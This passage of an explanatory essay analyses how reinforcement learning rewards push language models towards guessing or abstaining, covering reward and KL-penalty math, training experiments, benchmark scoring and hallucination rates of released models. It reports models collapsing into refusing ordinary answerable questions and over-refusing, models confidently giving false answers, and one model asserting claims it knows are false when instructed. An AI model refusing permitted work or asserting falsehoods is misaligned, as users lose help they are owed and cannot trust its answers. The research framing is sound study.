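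The KL penalty should discourage the model from always abstaining, because the reference model answered most questions, but the penalty is averaged over what the trained model writes, so its effect also weakens as answers become rare. The size of the penalty is limited too. If the reference model abstains 12 per cent of the time, the divergence for a model that always abstains is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.02 points per question, while always abstaining raises the reward before the penalty by about 1.3 points.

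The formula makes this precise. Let a be the probability that the model answers, and let v = ln(a/(1 − a)) be its log odds of answering, which is the quantity that training adjusts. The reference model's log odds are v₀. Che and colleagues' identity gives the rate at which the divergence changes as v changes:

d KL/dv = a(1 − a)(v − v₀)

If answering earns m points on average, the expected reward changes at the rate a(1 − a)m. The total push on v is therefore

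a(1 − a)[m − β(v − v₀)]

The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both parts, and it approaches zero as answering becomes rare. For a familiar question, where m is 0.45, with a reference model that answers 88 per cent of the time, the two forces towards answering are:

| Probability of answering | From the reward | From the KL penalty, before multiplying by β |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.041 | 0.38 |
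| 1% | 0.0045 | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 0.00045 | 0.0089 |

The model is much further from the reference model at 0.1 per cent than at 50 per cent, but the penalty pulls on it less than a fiftieth as strongly.

The proof requires that answering everything loses points on average, that the model can abstain during training, and that the decision on every question depends on a shared internal signal with a limited range. If any one of these conditions fails, the collapse doesn't occur in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse. For example, if training could adjust the decision on each question separately, the model would settle close to Chow's threshold.

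The collapse into total refusal is easy to miss because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering. The model can recover, but this can take an extremely long time. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would prevent total refusal, because the reversed divergence, like the one in pretraining, grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero.

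### How group normalisation changes the penalty

GRPO can also cancel out the size of a penalty, because it divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains seven abstentions that score 0 and one answer that scores r. The average is r/8, so the answer differs from it by 7r/8, and the standard deviation is √7|r|/8. The advantage is therefore √7 (about 2.65) for a right answer and −√7 for a wrong one, whatever the size of r. In this group, a 9-point penalty for an error has the same effect as a 1-point penalty.

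When answers are rare, most groups that contain any answer contain only one. The effective penalty is then 1, regardless of the intended penalty, and the threshold for answering is 50 per cent. With an intended penalty of 4.5, the model should abstain unless its answer has at least an 82 per cent chance of being right, but training also encourages answers with a chance between 50 and 82 per cent. Che and colleagues trained a small decision component on top of a frozen language model and confirmed that the intended penalty made no difference in this situation. Some variants of GRPO subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps the intended penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse.

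### The collapse in language models

To test the collapse itself, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions with a method that lacks this normalisation. The model had to start each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. They chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points.

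The researchers tracked 500 other questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to respond, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In control runs that removed only the reward signal from the difficult questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so the losses on difficult questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

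The only run of the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median then returned to 1.0, although the mean reached only 0.65. This recovery fits the theory, but a single run is weak evidence of how often or how soon recovery would happen.

As a remedy, Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, as in RLCR, then using a confidence threshold to decide when it abstains in use. They also recommend weighting correctness more heavily than the Brier term. RLCR weights them equally, which gives an expected reward of p², where p is the probability that the answer is correct, so a small improvement on questions the model nearly always gets wrong adds very little reward. With correctness weighted double, the 1.5B model's coverage, the share of questions it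 answered after the threshold was applied, rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. In these runs a simple classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they don't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

TruthRL used the same kind of reward without collapsing. Che and colleagues point out that it uses a penalty of 1, so an effective penalty of 1 makes no difference there. They add that its training questions may not meet the condition that answering everything loses points, especially if the model can consult documents. They warn that where the condition does hold, a reward that rises over a normal length of training may itself be a sign of collapse.

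This explanation fits Llama with documents, which got 60 per cent of CRAG right after training for correctness. It fits Qwen without documents less well, because that model got only 35 per cent right, and answering everything would have lost points if the training questions were as hard as the test ones. With the ternary reward, Qwen abstained on 66 per cent of CRAG, and its remaining answers were right nearly three times as often as wrong. One possible reason is that TruthRL's models write their abstentions freely, whereas Che and colleagues tested only a forced choice at the first token.

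The results of Jha and colleagues also match the condition. Without the option to abstain, Granite was right on 47 per cent of the questions. It abstained heavily only when the threshold was 50 or 65 per cent, where answering everything scores worse than abstaining. Qwen was right on 67.5 per cent, above every threshold in the experiment, and it never stopped answering. Granite's heavy abstention isn't clear evidence of a failure, because a model that couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones would score best in its position by refusing everything. The total refusal in the puzzle experiment is clearer evidence, because a model with the same design scored much better under the same penalty.

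### Letting the user set the threshold

A fixed penalty suits only one level of risk. A developer could instead state the desired accuracy in the prompt and train a single model to follow it. Mohamadi and colleagues tried a similar approach, stating the penalty λ in the prompt, but changing its value shifted the abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points between models trained separately. They suspected that the changing penalties acted partly as noise during training.

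*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of an earlier method of this kind to group normalisation. For a confidence target p, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −p/(1 − p), so answering beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above p. But most groups of sampled responses contain only one or two different scores. The model learns nothing from a group whose scores are all the same, and when there are two different scores, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size. The model then receives almost the same training signal for a target of 10 per cent as for one of 90 per cent.

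In RLEC, He and colleagues subtract the group's average score but don't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the 9-point penalty for an error at a target of 90 per cent can dominate training. They therefore multiply all the scores by (1 − p)ᵇ, where p is the target, and raise b from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a right answer at the 90 per cent target scores 0.1 and an error scores −0.9. This scaling keeps the large penalties from dominating and leaves the threshold unchanged.

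On eight sets of questions, raising the target from 10 to 90 per cent increased the abstention rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from about 19 to 49 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. When He and colleagues put the normalisation back, the model behaved almost identically at every target. With RLEC and a target of 0, where the model should always answer, it was right on 57.4 per cent of the questions, nearly matching the 58.2 per cent it reached with a correctness reward.

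Che and colleagues advise against training abstention as a response, but RLEC does so, with penalties as high as 9. It may have avoided the collapse they reported because the same model also trains on low targets, for which answering is usually better than abstaining, so answers never become rare.

The model still falls short of high targets, reaching 81 per cent when the target is 90. The shortfall is much larger on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions like the birthday example. The 4-billion-parameter model could answer only about 5 per cent of them, and its accuracy on those it chose to answer was on average 38 percentage points below the target. A 30-billion-parameter model did little better, with an average shortfall of 37 points, the same as RLCR at that size. Neither method reliably taught the models to recognise that they lacked a fact.

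He and colleagues also compared the two methods on all the questions together. With the larger model, RLEC missed its targets by an average of 0.1 percentage points and RLCR by 2.5. The misses are this small partly because easier questions make up for sets like SimpleQA. RLEC also had the better overall score, which counts the value of correct answers. With the smaller model, RLEC kept closer to its targets but RLCR had the better score.

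### How much over-refusal training causes

A model can be right to abstain on a question it could have answered correctly. In the MATH experiment, a penalty of 10 for wrong answers raised abstention by about 34 percentage points and lowered correct answers by 26 points. The model therefore declined many problems on which it had roughly a three-in-four chance of being right. It should have declined them, because a penalty of 10 makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 91 per cent. A user who would rather have those answers needs a smaller penalty.

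Some over-refusal goes beyond what the penalty justifies. When the puzzle model trained with λ = 1 abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it the same question again, up to 64 times. Abstention fell from 19.5 to 0.5 per cent, and correct answers rose from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent. About four in five of the new answers were right, far above the threshold of 50 per cent. The comparison is somewhat generous because it counts only the attempts on which the model answered, but it suggests that many of the original abstentions were unnecessary.

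Training a model to abstain on one subject can also make it refuse on another. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on CRAG, with "I don't know" as the demonstrated answer to each question the model had failed 256 times. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the share it solved then fell from 83 per cent to 2.4 per cent, and it abstained on 91.3 per cent. The model trained to say "I don't know" through reinforcement learning with the ternary reward, rather than through imitation, abstained on only 2.7 per cent and solved 84.6 per cent.

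Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tried to make the ternary reward more selective by adjusting it to the difficulty of each question. If a share c of the attempted answers in a group is right, their method adds 1 − 2c to the advantage of each abstention. In the birthday group, one of the five dates is right, so each abstention gains 0.6. If four were right, each abstention would lose 0.6. The adjustment changes sign at 50 per cent, which is also the ternary reward's threshold, so it strengthens the existing incentives without moving the threshold.

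They tested this on AbstentionBench, using a score that penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions. It beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 question sets, with almost the same accuracy. That is barely more than half, and each result comes from a single training run, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. They also tested direct preference optimisation on pairs that favoured "I don't know" over wrong answers. On a set that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, this reduced Llama's accuracy to 69.6 per cent, compared with more than 87 per cent for the other methods, because the model declined too many answerable questions.

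## Measurements of released models

Comparisons of released models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers usually change several things at once. But they can refute a general claim. A single model that was trained with reinforcement learning and abstains often would disprove the claim that such training always makes abstention rare.

### Tuned and untuned models from 2020 to 2023

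Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, provided the best-known evidence that later models guess more. (Lexin Zhou is not the Zhou whose group studied expressions of doubt.) They tested 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve from the open BLOOM project. Some were base models, which they call raw, and developers had tuned the others with demonstrations, human feedback or output filters.

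The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions, and reworked texts such as schedules and lists. Each question came in 15 wordings. A program sorted the roughly 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect, and avoidant.

Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers. They also gave more incorrect ones, because they avoided fewer questions. In the GPT family, avoidance fell steeply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less. Models made more errors on harder questions but, with a few weak exceptions, did not avoid them more often. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to check the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct.

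The fall in avoidance is weaker evidence than it seems that post-training replaces "I don't know" with a plausible answer, because the avoidant category also included any output that a reader couldn't interpret as an answer. Most of the raw models' avoidance was of this kind. For example, a base model might respond to an addition problem by writing three more addition problems, without saying that it doesn't know the answer. Much of the fall was therefore a change from irrelevant text to input-related answers, which is an expected effect of tuning.

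When the tuned models did avoid a question, they were more likely than the raw models to explain that they couldn't answer it. Zhou and colleagues welcome this change but found it inconsistent and too small to offset the general drop in avoidance.

The study also doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused that drop. In nine pairs of raw and tuned models with the same pretraining, the tuned models avoided questions much less often and erred much more often. But six of the pairs are BLOOM models, which were tuned only by supervised fine-tuning on many tasks. The other three are Llama 2 models, whose tuning included reinforcement learning from human feedback. The same pattern appeared in both families, so reinforcement learning isn't necessary for it. Errors also became more common as raw models grew larger.

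Zhou and colleagues suggest that the results reflect developers' desire for high benchmark scores and for models that look diligent because they always say something meaningful. They cite earlier work that aimed for assistants that were "never evasive". If so, developers with other aims could get different results from similar methods.

These findings are dated, because the newest models tested are from 2023 and the study left out models that reason at length or use tools. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models attempting tasks that were beyond them, but describe these examples as anecdotal. In *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (2025), Moros-Daval, a member of the group, proposes adding abstention after training by estimating the model's confidence in each answer and replacing the answer with "I don't know" if the confidence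 is below a threshold such as 80 per cent.

### Two reasoning models on the same questions

More recent models differ widely in how often they abstain. Kalai and colleagues gave two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the later GPT-5-mini, the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. These are short factual questions, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president. They asked each question once on its own and once with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess:

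| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini and GPT-5-mini score about the same when both have to guess, which shows that they have similar knowledge of the answers. By default, o4-mini guessed and GPT-5-mini mostly declined to answer. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini.

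OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning, so both models were trained this way. One abstained on fewer than 3 per cent of the questions and the other on almost two thirds. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't determine how often a model abstains. The comparison doesn't show what caused the difference, because OpenAI may have changed the rewards, the demonstrations or both.

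GPT-5-mini also chose well which questions to decline. By default it answered 36.8 per cent of all the questions and got 43 per cent of those right. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7 per cent, but its share of correct answers across all questions rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If the accuracy of its original answers didn't change, about 9 per cent of the additional answers were right.

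GPT-5-mini still answered too often if an error loses one point and a correct answer earns one. Under that scoring, answering improves the expected score only when the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be correct, and fewer than half of GPT-5-mini's default answers were correct. It would have scored −4.8 points per 100 questions, compared with 0 for a model that never answered and −56.2 for o4-mini.

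Published abstention rates can vary considerably between runs. In the GPT-5 system card figures that Kalai and colleagues quoted earlier, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent of SimpleQA questions, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong. This is apparently the same model with different settings, so a gap of a few points between two models from different reports means little.

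### Telling the model how errors count

Kalai and colleagues also tested four larger models on SimpleQA in February 2026. They report each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1 for each error. Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, and the remaining responses are abstentions. The results are accurate to within a point or two.

They repeated the test with a simple check against guessing. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the program returned the first answer, and otherwise it returned "I don't know". These are the results without and with the check:

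| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Without the check, only Claude Opus 4.5 abstained often. The other three guessed on most of the questions they couldn't answer correctly, as expected of models trained with reinforcement learning if the third step of the claim is right. But they had information they could have used to decide when to abstain. Asking Grok 4 twice cut its wrong answers by about two thirds.

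The check lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points. A developer who ranks models by accuracy would therefore reject it, which is how Kalai and colleagues explain why models still guess.

They then added the scoring rule to each question. The prompt stated that an abstention would earn a certain fraction of a point, such as 0.5, which sets the same threshold as a penalty for errors. With one exception, the models abstained more often each time the threshold rose. This is how stating the rule changed their average scores when an error cost one point:

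| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A sentence in the prompt made GPT-5 and Grok 4 considerably more careful, so part of their guessing is a default that the user can change. But the adjustment was too small when the penalty for errors was higher. With a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 per cent of a model's answers were right, even though the prompt had asked it to answer only when it was more than 75 per cent confident.

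When the prompt stated the rule, the check improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining cannot raise the score at zero, and the procedure there was different. The model picked the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by only one or two points. Kalai and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with stated rules would encourage developers to adopt methods that reduce hallucination.

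They also caution that this wasn't a controlled comparison between developers, since each model ran with its default settings. People rarely tell a model how sure it should be before answering, so the results without such a rule are closer to what they will see in ordinary use.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards, mostly in June 2025, to find out how common it is to give no credit for abstaining. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams with no option for "I don't know". Omni-MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR, Humanity's Last Exam and the hardest problems in MATH compare answers with a reference. SWE-bench tests whether a change to a program fixes a fault, and scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a faulty repair. IFEval checks whether a response follows instructions such as avoiding commas, so an abstention would be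 very unlikely to pass.

Only WildBench, which uses language models to grade responses to real users' requests, gives abstentions any credit, and that credit is small. On its ten-point scale, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4, while a fair response with some issues, such as hallucinations, scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer. Language-model graders can make this worse, because they sometimes mark long but incorrect responses as correct.

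Some tests do reward abstention. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a question about which of two people seen fleeing a bombing planted the bomb, and the right answer is that one can't tell. BBQ is in the same collection as five of the ten benchmarks, but not on the leaderboard that the collection's website lists first.

A benchmark changes a model only if developers use its scores to choose data, methods or the version they release. Kalai and colleagues say this happens throughout development, which is plausible, but they don't measure it. The connection is more direct when a benchmark comes with training problems, as MATH does. Experiments such as those of Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained models on its problems with a correctness reward, so abstentions received the same score in training as on the test.

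Newer benchmarks have begun to penalise fabrication. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, by Artificial Analysis, describes a test of legal work, built with the company Harvey, in which an AI agent gets no credit for a document containing a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other criterion. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. It subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and doesn't penalise refusals.

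### Rates in reasoning models since 2024

The most discussed case of a newer reasoning model that invents more comes from OpenAI. In its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, the company reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI said o3 gets more right and more wrong because it makes more claims overall. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37 per cent unanswered and o3 only 8 per cent. OpenAI had also scaled up reinforcement learning between the two models, so the third step predicts this drop. But the models differed in other ways, and o4-mini is smaller and knows less. GPT-5-mini, released a few months later, abstained far more than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

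AA-Omniscience allows a wider comparison. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, including refusals and partial answers. Zhou and colleagues used almost the same measure for the older models. A rate of 86 per cent means that a model gives a wrong answer to 86 per cent of the questions it fails to answer correctly, not to 86 per cent of all questions.

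If A is a model's accuracy, H its hallucination rate and N its net score, all as fractions, then the share of wrong answers is H(1 − A), and

N = A − H(1 − A), so A = (N + H)/(1 + H)

Any two of these figures therefore give the third. For April 2026, Artificial Analysis lists a net score of 20 points and an accuracy of 57 per cent for GPT-5.5, which implies that it was wrong on 37 per cent of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 86 per cent. The blogger karozieminski, in *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, gives the same rate, along with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. We can work out the remaining figures in the same way, and add two models from the October 2026 results on version 1.1:

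| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, April | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, October | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. Even so, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were right about equally often, but GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers about eight times as often. Both come from developers that use reinforcement learning heavily. How much a model knows and how often it guesses are evidently separate, and training can change one without the other.

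A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October, at 4 per cent, but its net score wasn't among the three highest, the lowest of which was 46. The formula implies that it answered at most about 48 per cent of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered at least half. In September, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters. A small model can achieve such a rate by declining nearly every question.

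The rates also don't steadily rise or fall as developers release new models. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28 per cent, less than a third of the rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Less than a year later, Google's models had the two lowest rates on version 1.1 of the benchmark.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ranking in September with a net score of 44 points, compared with 20 for GPT-5.5 in April. Claude models had the three highest accuracies, the lowest of which was 65 per cent, so GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was at most about 65 per cent. It therefore got at most 21 per cent of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered at least 14 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.5.

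Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. The two increases nearly cancel, so its net score is only slightly lower. By contrast, Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report on Claude Opus 5, describes that model as more prone to hallucinations than the earlier Fable 5.

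Claude Opus 5.5 was second on version 1.1, with a net score of 48 in its strongest setting. Its accuracy in that setting was at most about 66 per cent, so it was wrong on no more than 18 per cent of the questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model was correct on 60.1 per cent of a company set of hard questions and unsure on 12.9 per cent. It was wrong on the other 27 per cent, about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. These are among the most capable models available, and they still often give a false answer when they don't know the right one.

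### What developers' own reports can show

OpenAI measured hallucination in GPT-6 Astra by having it respond to conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the reported ones. The improvement was greatest when the models had little time to reason.

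OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually difficult and that error rates on them don't represent ordinary use. The rates may also make a new model look better than it is, because users selected the conversations for an older model's mistakes, and a different model will often avoid those particular mistakes even if it makes just as many elsewhere. Both measures count errors and treat correct answers and abstentions alike, so a lower error rate could reflect more knowledge, more abstentions or both.

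Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to measuring whether a model admits ignorance. OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a search, but with a search tool that doesn't work, and counts how often the final message fails to mention this. The model should report the missing source of information, much as it should report a missing fact. With maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so ten times as often as Astra.

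OpenAI credits its models' improvements in alignment (how well they follow their developers' intentions) to changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining data to the way it grades responses during reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much any one change contributed. Nor can they separate the effects of individual training changes in any other comparison between model generations, including those in which hallucination increased.

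### How models represent what they know

Measurements inside a model can show whether it distinguishes questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, and whether that distinction affects its decision to answer. Researchers make these measurements by breaking the model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that become active for a recognisable kind of input, such as the name of a famous person.

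Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active by default when a user asks a question and leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When the question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress the circuit, and the model answers. For the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the circuit stays active and the model declines to answer.

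To test this, the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers while asking about Batkin, and the model fairly consistently answered that he played chess. They think similar errors occur naturally when the model recognises a name but has little other information about the person, because recognising the name is enough to switch off the default and the model then produces an answer.

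This is the opposite of what the second step of the claim describes, at least for one chatbot. The model declines to answer questions by default and needs a positive signal before it will answer. A base model has no reason to treat every question this way, since ordinary text is full of answers, and Anthropic attributes the declining to training against hallucination. The company also cautions that its method captures only part of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

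Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the origin of the signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They compared the base model's internal activity for athletes, films, cities and songs it could recall facts about with its activity for those it couldn't. Some features were active for known entities of all four kinds, and others were active for unknown ones.

They then used the same features to steer the chat version of the model. Strengthening the feature for unknown entities made the model refuse questions about entities it knew. Strengthening the feature for known entities made it invent details about entities it would normally decline to discuss. The features came from the base model, so pretraining had already produced a signal of familiarity, which chat training apparently connected to refusal.

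Together, these studies suggest that post-training can add abstention by building on a model's existing ability to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. That fits the theory of pretraining well, because this ability helps a model predict text whether or not it abstains on unfamiliar names. However, neither study followed a single model through reinforcement learning, so they don't show which stage of post-training links the ability to abstention, or whether a correctness reward would later weaken that link.

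Later work gives some reason to think that reinforcement learning could make models prefer a plausible answer to "I don't know". In AbstentionBench, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, and Che and colleagues' experiments, the models' decisions about whether to answer diverged from what they knew.

Familiarity is also a crude signal for this decision, because a model may have learned a lot about an actor but not the actor's birthday. If a familiar name is enough to suppress the default, the model will be most likely to guess about people whose names are familiar but about whom it has learned little else. A model that learns more names might then guess more often, even with the same post-training. This could be one reason larger models don't always abstain more reliably than small ones, though none of these studies tested it.

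Scott Alexander points out that features related to deception are active during hallucinations, and he takes this as a sign that the model is knowingly guessing. But researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and a feature that is active for lies may also be active for fiction, role play or any statement the model represents as doubtful. Its activity during a hallucination therefore doesn't establish an intention to deceive. The Batkin experiment produced a hallucination by making an unfamiliar name seem familiar, without changing a feature for deception.

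Anthropic reports a clearer case of a model asserting something it has reason to believe is false. Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert claims it knows to be false, if it judges that they would do little harm. The company lists this separately from errors on factual questions. To show that ordinary hallucinations are similar, researchers would need to compare the features during false answers with those during correct answers to equally difficult questions, and then suppress the features. The features would be part of the cause if the model began to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but more likely a by-product if it made up a different answer.
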